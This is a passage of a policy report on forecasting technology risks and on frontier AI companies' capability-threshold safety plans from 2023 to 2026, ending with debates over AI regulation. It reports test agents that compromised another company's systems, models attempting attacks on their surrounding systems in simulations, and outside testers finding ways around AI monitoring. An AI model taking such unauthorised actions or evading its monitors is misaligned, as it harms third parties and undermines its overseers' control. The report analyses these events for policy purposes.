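| Passenger spaceflight | Later | Blurred | Late? | No |
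| Mammal cloning | Sooner | Clear | Ready | No |
| Fusion power stations | Later | Not tested | Not needed yet | No |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | Never, so far | Not tested | Not needed yet | No |
| Large nuclear reactors | No dated forecast | Blurred | Ready? | No |
| Internet routing | No dated forecast | Blurred | Late | Yes? |
| Medical software | No dated forecast | Blurred | Late | Unclear |
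| Heritable gene editing | No dated forecast | Clear? | Late | Yes? |

Several of these codings are debatable. Physicists were keeping fission research secret five years before the first bomb, but an open paper had already alerted the German government. The reactor rules and the large-scale cooling test came before Three Mile Island partly by luck. Anyone who accepts Russia's view of autonomous weapons, or the industry's view of spaceflight, would say that safeguards there are not needed yet. Driverless cars came later than their makers promised, but drivers were treating other cars as driverless years before then.

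The two doubtful entries for harm are weak for different reasons. False route announcements did damage, but secure routing might have been too slow for the computers of the 1980s. The birth of the gene-edited twins was a clear event, but there was no way to tell when "broad societal consensus" existed, and nobody has shown that the edits injured the children.

Even fission is a weaker example than it looks of a technology arriving sooner than predicted. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, and when a colleague asked what he meant, he said ten percent. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a post on LessWrong, points out that this may have been a good estimate, since events with a ten percent chance happen one time in ten. The physicist Isidor Rabi told Fermi that ten percent was not remote if people might die of it.

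The totals below are this report's own count. The ranges show how far each total would move if every doubtful coding were reversed and every "unclear" case were settled one way or the other.

| Outcome | Five cases that meet the rule | Range | All twelve cases | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage came sooner than expected | 2 | 2–3 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Boundary was blurred | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6–7 |
| Safeguards were late | 4 | 2–5 | 7 | 5–9 |
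| Harm is traceable to the delay | 1 | 1–3 | 3 | 1–6 |

Safeguards often came late under any of these codings. It is much less certain how often the delay caused harm, which could be in one case in twelve or in half of them.

The count also depends on whether "publicly" in the rule excludes the two atomic cases. If it does, three remain. The boundary was blurred and safeguards were late in all three, and one led to traceable harm. But the stage did not clearly come sooner than expected in any of them. The evidence for early arrival therefore comes almost entirely from nuclear physics and cloning.

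### Why the totals are not a rate

Historians and campaigners write about cases in which something went wrong. Suppose governments decide to wait on 100 technologies and ten of those decisions end badly. If people write up half the failures but only one in twenty of the other 90 decisions, the record will contain five failures and four or five successes. A reader would conclude that waiting fails about half the time, when the true figure is 10 percent.

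The successes missing from the table are mostly cases where a stage of the technology never arrived. Fusion power and nanomachines are included because they were famous, but forgotten technologies leave few records of anyone deciding not to regulate them. The table also has no cases where a stage arrived about when people expected, although such cases must exist.

Writers can also pick up their examples from one another. *Failures in technology forecasting?* notes that Toby Ord, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all drew on the same few stories about atomic energy and flight. Someone looking for expert blunders could find four good ones whether experts were right 1 percent or 99 percent of the time, so finding them is very little evidence of how often experts are right. One of the stories is also poorly documented. Wilbur Wright is supposed to have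 predicted in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the evidence is his own recollection in a speech seven years later.

Hand-picked cases can still set a minimum rate. In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that if there have been only 100 important technologies, and two of them took nearly everyone by surprise, then the rate of such surprises is at least 2 percent. The cases here similarly support the conclusion that late safeguards and blurred boundaries happen often enough that a plan should allow for them, but the table isn't enough to estimate how likely they are next time.

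Counting also gives every case equal weight, even though passenger spaceflight involves a small number of volunteers and a failure to control nuclear weapons could kill more people than every other case in the table combined. The cases are not independent either, since four of the twelve concern nuclear energy.

### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the best-known collection of late safeguards, was not meant to be a fair sample. It covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, X-rays and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Experts on each hazard reported when the first credible warning came, what regulators did, what the costs and benefits were, and what others could learn. *Twelve late lessons* states that the gap between warning and effective action was often years or decades, and in some cases more than a century.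 The first clear warning about asbestos dates from 1898.

All 14 were cases in which action came late, so they show how slow regulators can be but not what is typical. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. They also found that their experts had the most trouble fully answering the question about costs and benefits. Without a full answer, it is difficult to say how much better earlier action would have been. The agency concedes in its conclusions that too much precaution "can also be expensive".

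In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a journal review of the volume, Maynard praised the accounts and agreed that some warnings had clearly deserved more attention. He thought others were less clear, and called a few cases, including growth hormones for livestock and benzene in petrol, more controversial.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added many more cases. Its editors chose the topics with help from an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and an academy of environmental health scientists. They looked for authors who had already studied a hazard extensively, and outside experts reviewed the chapters. This approach tends to produce informed histories, but people who have spent years on a hazard are likely to think it deserved more attention.

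Most of these histories also concern a slightly different argument. Asbestos, for example, was already making workers ill when officials failed to act. The two volumes are strong evidence that institutions can ignore a warning for decades, but weaker evidence about forecasts and thresholds.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

The 2013 volume tried to correct the imbalance with a chapter on precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. For that chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had first published the analysis in a 2007 journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

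To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. The list of all 88 cases divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
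| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Much of the list came from a few books by critics of regulation. Their poor examples included damage to the ozone layer, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Few of the critics' examples held up, even though they had good reason to pick their best ones.

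However, four out of 88 is not the error rate of precaution, because the 32 uncertain cases may include more false alarms and the 11 unregulated ones could not have counted as false alarms. The review judged another 32 cases to be either real risks or false alarms, and four of those, or one in eight, were false alarms. Nor do the four cases show that a precautionary approach is "nearly always beneficial", as PreventionWeb argues in its summary of the 2013 volume, because a rule against a real risk can still cost more than it saves.

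In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that the review called many risks real although nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the dioxin risks were real. Such criteria could hide false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but think their main finding would still hold.

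In a commentary published on Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, similarly complains that the definition excludes any scare that regulators did not act on, however much trouble it caused. The group wrongly says that the review called the evidence on the MMR vaccine uncertain. The review put the vaccine among the unregulated alarms. The case still illustrates the group's point, because parents refused a safe vaccine even though no regulator had advised against it.

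The definition makes false alarms hard to find. The table of historical cases similarly makes harm from waiting hard to find, because it includes only harm that someone has traced to the delay. Both counts have too many uncertain cases to ignore.

Only two of the four false alarms concerned a technology: warning labels on saccharin and the slow approval of food irradiation in the United States. The other two were responses to disease. In 1971 American officials had farmers plant extra maize because they expected a crop blight to be as destructive as it had been the year before. In 1976 President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu after an outbreak at an army base. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million vaccinations because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease.

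One of the government's vaccine advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer. By some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others rejected this during a coffee break because they worried that people would fall ill before the vaccine could reach them. The worry was reasonable, because in 1957 flu had arrived before most of the vaccine was in use. But a plan to distribute the stored vaccine faster might have avoided the choice between vaccinating everyone and being too late.

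### Fairer samples

A researcher can reduce the bias by choosing cases before looking at how they turned out. The sociologist Allan Mazur came close to this by using 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had already listed. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur chose old cases because later knowledge made it easier to judge which warnings had been right. But Lawless drew on stories that had made the news, so quiet successes and ignored dangers are probably missing.

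In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues compiled a list of 2,878 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 at random, and compared how early and how strictly the United States and Europe had regulated each one between 1970 and 2004. The political scientist David Vogel had argued from selected cases that the United States was more cautious than Europe until about 1990 and less cautious afterwards. Only five of the 100 risks showed that reversal. The most common pattern, found in about a third of the sample, was that both were equally cautious throughout.

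Wiener and colleagues were defending their own book against Vogel's, and Vogel objected that their count gave minor risks the same weight as major ones. They replied that tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, arguably the deadliest risks in either book, did not fit his pattern either. Vogel's individual histories were mostly sound, and the two books usually agreed where they covered the same risk, but on this evidence he went wrong when he generalised from those histories. Generalising from other collections of famous cases, including the twelve in the table, could mislead in the same way.

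The random sample doesn't show how often waiting fails, because it compares two governments that may both have acted too late. Researchers could use the same list to find out, but for each risk in a random sample they would need to record when the first credible warning came, whether anyone argued for waiting, when a safeguard took effect and when serious harm began.

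## AI safety plans tied to capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have stated in advance which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards, then announced how close each new model came to them. Most of the historical cases lack a dated record of this kind. Outsiders can compare the announcements with the earlier promises, though the companies wrote most of the documents themselves.

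### How a threshold plan works

The plans follow the if-then form Karnofsky described. A company tests each new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) for dangerous capabilities named in advance. If the model has reached a threshold, the company must apply matching safeguards or stop.

Some of these safeguards prevent misuse. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, programs that check questions and answers and block the worst of them. Other safeguards prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without classifiers and train away its refusals.

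Testing is the hard part because companies cannot let amateurs try to make weapons with a model's help. Testers instead use substitutes such as exam questions, simulated tasks and supervised laboratory work with harmless materials. A model that fails an easy substitute is very unlikely to help amateurs make weapons, but passing is much weaker evidence that it would, as with the virology test.

Companies try to set a warning level somewhat below the real threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a buffer large enough that a model just under the warning level would need about six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous. Reviewing the first year in its policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) reports that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide this buffer. Its methods could not predict capabilities that precisely, so it had relied on observation and "rough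 predictions". It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

### Three versions of the plan

The three companies issued their plans within eight months of one another.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the plan | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| First issued | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
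| Thresholds | At first, AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on) | High and Critical ratings for each danger | Critical Capability Levels for each danger |
| Left for later | Most of ASL-4 and above | Which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model | Which safeguards each level would require |

Anthropic's levels were bundles of safeguards. The company described ASL-3 in detail in 2023 but left ASL-4 and beyond "largely undefined" because it was hard to choose safeguards for models still several generations away, according to its account of a later rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). This applied the "too early" argument to the details of a safeguard. That was reasonable in 2023, provided that somebody filled in the details before they were needed.

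Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates each model separately for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the ability to improve AI itself. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The April 2025 version did not list the safeguards for a Critical model, but it required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified them.

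The first version of Google DeepMind's safety plan described several grades of security and protection against misuse, but the company put off deciding which grade each capability level needed. It recommended security grades in a February 2025 revision. Later that year, its Gemini 2.5 models set off early warnings for hacking and weapons of mass destruction, although the company did not conclude that any of them had reached the capability level in either area.

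All three companies also reserved some freedom to relax their safeguards if rivals were less careful. OpenAI, for example, said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. The plans were voluntary at first. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such plans, though the companies still choose most of the contents.

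### Biological weapons

In October 2024 Anthropic described the ASL-3 safeguards it was building, including real-time classifiers and a procedure for finding and fixing new jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. It put the safeguards into use in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model could give serious help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could.

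OpenAI did much the same. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. The following month it applied them to a new product, ChatGPT agent, without proof that the product had crossed the threshold. Both companies built safeguards because of their thresholds, before any disaster had occurred. Anthropic credits the need to comply with ASL-3 for its increasingly accurate classifiers, and found the cost to the business reasonable.

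The ASL-3 safeguards also had weaknesses. Eight days before activating them, Anthropic amended a footnote in the security standard so that it no longer required protection against a wider group of sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, and few companies could stop such people, but it shows how easily a company can adjust a standard just before having to meet it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and it raised its assessment of the weapons risk.

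#### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026 and gave three reasons. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anthropic's models now passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

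Anthropic had supported a large trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, partly because newer and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) records the release of the next version on 9 November, 69 days later. At that pace, the company would release two more models before a six-month trial of one model reported its results.

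Another of Anthropic's reasons was political. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but federal policy in the United States had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said that some safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report in which RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

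The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. Critics thought Anthropic had given up the most important part of its 2023 policy. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the 2023 policy had bound the company to pause if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, which any company can do without a policy.

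Anthropic's diagnosis was honest and mostly convincing. If nobody could achieve the highest level of security, keeping the promise would eventually have meant stopping while competitors continued. But the 2023 policy already required a pause in that situation, and Anthropic removed the requirement while it was still some way from having to pause.

It has since become less clear whether models have reached the next threshold up. Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 covers the safety tests of Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.1. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

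### Automated AI research

Companies worry about AI that does AI research because capabilities might then improve faster than people can build safeguards. Anthropic has changed its threshold for this capability several times. From March 2025 the threshold had two levels. A model would reach the lower one by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

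On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. It had therefore promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly stronger model, whether or not the model reached that level. This was a sensible response to an unclear threshold, because the report was close to what the policy would have required if the model had reached it.

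Two weeks later, the rewritten policy set a new test: whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the models' progress or the researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the models' progress.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the definition in force by November. A company can meet the threshold either with a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by doubling the pace of progress, meaning "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at a baseline rate. The doubling counts only if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial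 part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

The baseline also changed. The February wording used progress from 2018 to 2024, while the later definition compares the current pace with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Suppose models improved by 10 points a year up to 2024, and that more staff and chips alone would now raise this to 15. A pace of 25 would be more than double the old baseline, but doubling the new one would require 30.

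There is a good argument for the change, because the danger comes from AI speeding up its own development, and a company that moves faster only because it hired more people has not created that danger. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI, so the new threshold depends on an estimate, while the old one could, at least in principle, rely on a historical figure.

#### METR's reviews

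The evaluator METR has repeatedly checked Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

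Anthropic said in the August report that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. It was less definite in the version it showed METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in that version and called the estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

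On 5 November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The public learned of the disagreement 113 days after 15 July.

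These reviews were much better informed than most outside criticism, but readers cannot check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a lighter October review, which covered a different section of its risk report, on models that act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic did not use the veto, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company made no redactions.

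#### The prospectus and the system card

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and securities law requires a company to warn investors about risks. It issued three versions of its prospectus in fifteen days. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rijo (2026) quotes this passage in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

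Anthropic filed the third version on 10 November, having now decided that the company met the threshold. Zinner quotes its explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 with a system card in which it judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

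The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is going. The policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one, which is useful because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research behind it is finished. METR's own tests are consistent with the card. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. It formed this view in September, before it finished studying Anthropic's internal data.

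Even so, it is an odd way to announce one of the most important thresholds in the policy. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website two days later. The prospectus did not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or when. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz titled his section on the card's treatment of this risk "We Are Being Gaslit Here". That accusation goes too far if the company was revising its view from week to week, as the three versions suggest. But someone who read only the card would not have learned that Anthropic was about to declare the threshold met.

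The three companies now report different results on automated research, partly because they assess different things. In November OpenAI rated an externally released model High for self-improvement for the first time. Its 2025 definition of High is help equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind reported in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon that the model had reached neither of its two levels, one for automating research and one for accelerating it. FutureSearch estimated a chance of about 31 percent that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of them before the end of 2027. These ratings don't show which company's AI contributes most to its research.

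### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's hacking thresholds produced the fastest sequence of decisions so far. In February 2026, the company released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and about six months later it had to consider the next rating.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days since 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its unreleased model Astra | 0 |
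| 18 August | Described its pauses in training and its new monitoring | 11 |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run | 21 |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical | 25 |
| 3 September | Released Astra | 27 |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached its first conclusion on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests, and published it the next day. The company stopped all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says the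 framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

Confirming the rating took another three and a half weeks. Astra scored 100 percent on a standard test of turning known flaws into attacks. But some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched it break through the defences of a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

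#### The pauses

The capability threshold was only one of OpenAI's reasons for pausing training. In a security incident, agents that OpenAI was testing compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Astra was not involved in the incident.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both this event and the possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. On 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move many Astra workloads to more secure systems, and its largest planned training run was on hold. The company restarted a large run ten days later, once the new requirements were in force, but was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

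OpenAI stopped only part of the work. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but some work continued under the new controls while OpenAI wrote the requirements. Continuing may have been safer than it sounds, since the company moved safety research to the secure systems first. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model because of its hacking ability.

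#### The new monitoring

Before the summer's events, OpenAI monitored its own AI agents mainly in the work it considered riskiest, and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. Afterwards it made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. From 7 August, OpenAI also monitored all other internal use of Astra with tools.

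The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

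Monitoring takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 percent of what the monitored activity uses. The rule about false alarms is also demanding, because it makes stopping the default when people are unsure.

The release version of Astra had further safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, it refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In simulations designed to elicit attacks on the systems around the model, Sol without its usual safeguards attempted them 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features at first.

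These figures come from the company that wanted to release the model. The monitoring has had some outside testing. According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks in 2026 looking for ways around OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had earlier found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in the same way. Such tests are meant to find weaknesses, but the results mean that neither company had a finished safeguard.

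### The first four claims on this record

These plans do not assume that the dangerous stage is far off, and this proved to be their main strength. OpenAI wrote its framework when no model was close to a High rating, and within three years it had given models that rating for all three dangers and a Critical rating for hacking. The companies did not publish predicted dates for these stages, so there is no way to show that they came early. But the companies did postpone some work because the stages seemed far off. Anthropic put off writing its fourth level because the models that would need it were generations away. When it rewrote the policy 29 months later, most of that level was still blank. Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold for accelerating AI research. The closest equivalent in its 2025 policy would have required safeguards beyond the third level.

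It was easiest to tell whether a model had reached a threshold when testers could safely make it demonstrate the dangerous ability. They can do this for hacking, because the tests can run entirely on computers and an attack either works or fails. OpenAI took 25 days to settle the question for Astra. Biology tests need people and laboratories, and after more than a year of them Anthropic still could not say whether its models had definitely crossed its original threshold. Automated research is harder still to assess, because the abilities grow gradually and testers have to estimate how fast progress would be without them.

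The companies made up for much of this uncertainty by treating a threshold as crossed whenever they could not rule it out. That is why Anthropic had safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 and OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026. Anthropic itself identified a limit to this method, which is that a company can impose safeguards on itself because of a doubt but has only a weak argument for asking competitors and governments to do the same.

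Safeguards were ready in time when companies had started on them early. Anthropic worked on ASL-3 for at least seven months before needing it. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first doubt about it, but was adding to defences it had strengthened with each model since February. By RAND's assessment, no lead time would have been enough for a company acting alone to reach the highest level of security.

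The Hugging Face incident is evidence against the assumption that serious harm will occur only after a model reaches the threshold. No model had a Critical rating at the time, so OpenAI's framework did not require special safeguards during development for the agents involved. OpenAI later found that the safeguards on its released products would probably have prevented the incident. It therefore had the safeguards in time, but had not applied them to its own tests because its plan tied most protections to release.

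Both companies acted when their models reached the thresholds, whereas Congress did not act at the equivalent point for passenger spaceflight. Both spent money on safeguards that they might otherwise have postponed, and OpenAI accepted weeks of delay on its most important product. These sacrifices were fairly small, however, because each company knew roughly what it had to build and could expect to release its model soon afterwards.

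The threshold for automated research may require more safeguards, but so far it has led to fewer. When Anthropic declared the threshold met, the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy includes plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for dangerous behaviour by staff or models. The policy also sets out stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

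In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could catch up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports this call alongside METR's estimate that the company was improving its own models about twice as fast as a year earlier. By then, according to Rijo, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and the buildings and equipment to house it. A company with those obligations can delay a model for a month but would find it very hard to stop development for a year.

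## When to write binding AI rules, and how to repair threshold plans

A company that would lose too much by stopping alone might stop if the law made its competitors stop too. Legislators have argued since 2023 about when to write such laws, and the first big American fight was over a California bill, SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

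### The case for waiting

Before the veto, policy analyst Dean Ball called the bill premature in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*. He thought clear evidence of catastrophic risk might come soon, and he did not say that dangerous models were far off. If that evidence came, he thought, legislators could write a more precise law, and Congress would be more likely to write it than a single state. He also thought regulating "almost entirely speculative risks" would set a bad precedent for other new technologies.

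Ball argued that someone who thinks waiting is dangerous has to believe three things. Models would leap from nearly harmless to catastrophic. They would be out of control, because a developer released one openly or guarded it badly, or because a malicious group built its own. And policymakers would stay indifferent while this happened, probably over 6 to 18 months. He found the leap believable but the combination very unlikely. He pointed out that the federal government had taken radical control of the economy within weeks during the pandemic.

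Governments did react to evidence, as he predicted. According to the think tank LawAI, Representative Lori Trahan backed a federal AI bill because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. She and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the core of the bill as the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, seven weeks after the first draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The executive branch moved even faster. On 12 June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two new models, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes.

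But Ball's list leaves out lead time. Even without a sudden leap, policymakers can be alarmed and still finish writing rules too late. OpenAI's models went from their first High rating for hacking to a Critical one in about seven months. People had time to notice, but most legislatures couldn't have acted that quickly. The FRONTIER Act was still not law in early December 2026. Ball also expected companies to keep control of their models by watching customers for misuse, but the agents that compromised Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests.

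Newsom gave different reasons for his veto. He agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of what people used them for, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He was objecting to this particular safeguard, and his argument did not depend on the danger being distant.

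In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, drastic restrictions designed for superintelligence would do harm, for example by concentrating AI in a few companies. They still want governments to prepare, with stronger defences, incident reporting and research on risks. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect employment to change gradually, but a weaker reason to relax about hacking. Attackers do not have to wait for institutions to adopt AI, although defenders can use the same tools.

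Some supporters of regulation also worried that premature rules would cause a backlash. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that if companies spent months testing and filling in forms for plainly harmless models, people would decide that the dangers were nonsense and turn against regulation for a long time.

This is plausible, but in the United States the mood changed without any such experience. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that many governments prioritized safety in 2023, and that the federal government later opposed state rules on frontier AI because it feared overregulation. No American law had yet set binding safety limits for frontier models, so delaying such limits had not prevented a backlash.

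### The case against waiting for proof

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that good policy needs evidence, but they object to setting the standard of proof so high that governments neglect risks that are hard to study. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and AI companies control much of the evidence about their own models. The paper concludes that the first rules should make the evidence easier to get. It lists 15 goals for such rules, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

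After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They argued that policymakers can use simulations, modelling and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. The experts did not take a position on whether AI's most extreme risks were real, but warned that inaction would be very harmful if they were.

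Newsom then signed California's SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, presents it as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, public bodies check their claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. Ball was one of the guide's advisers.

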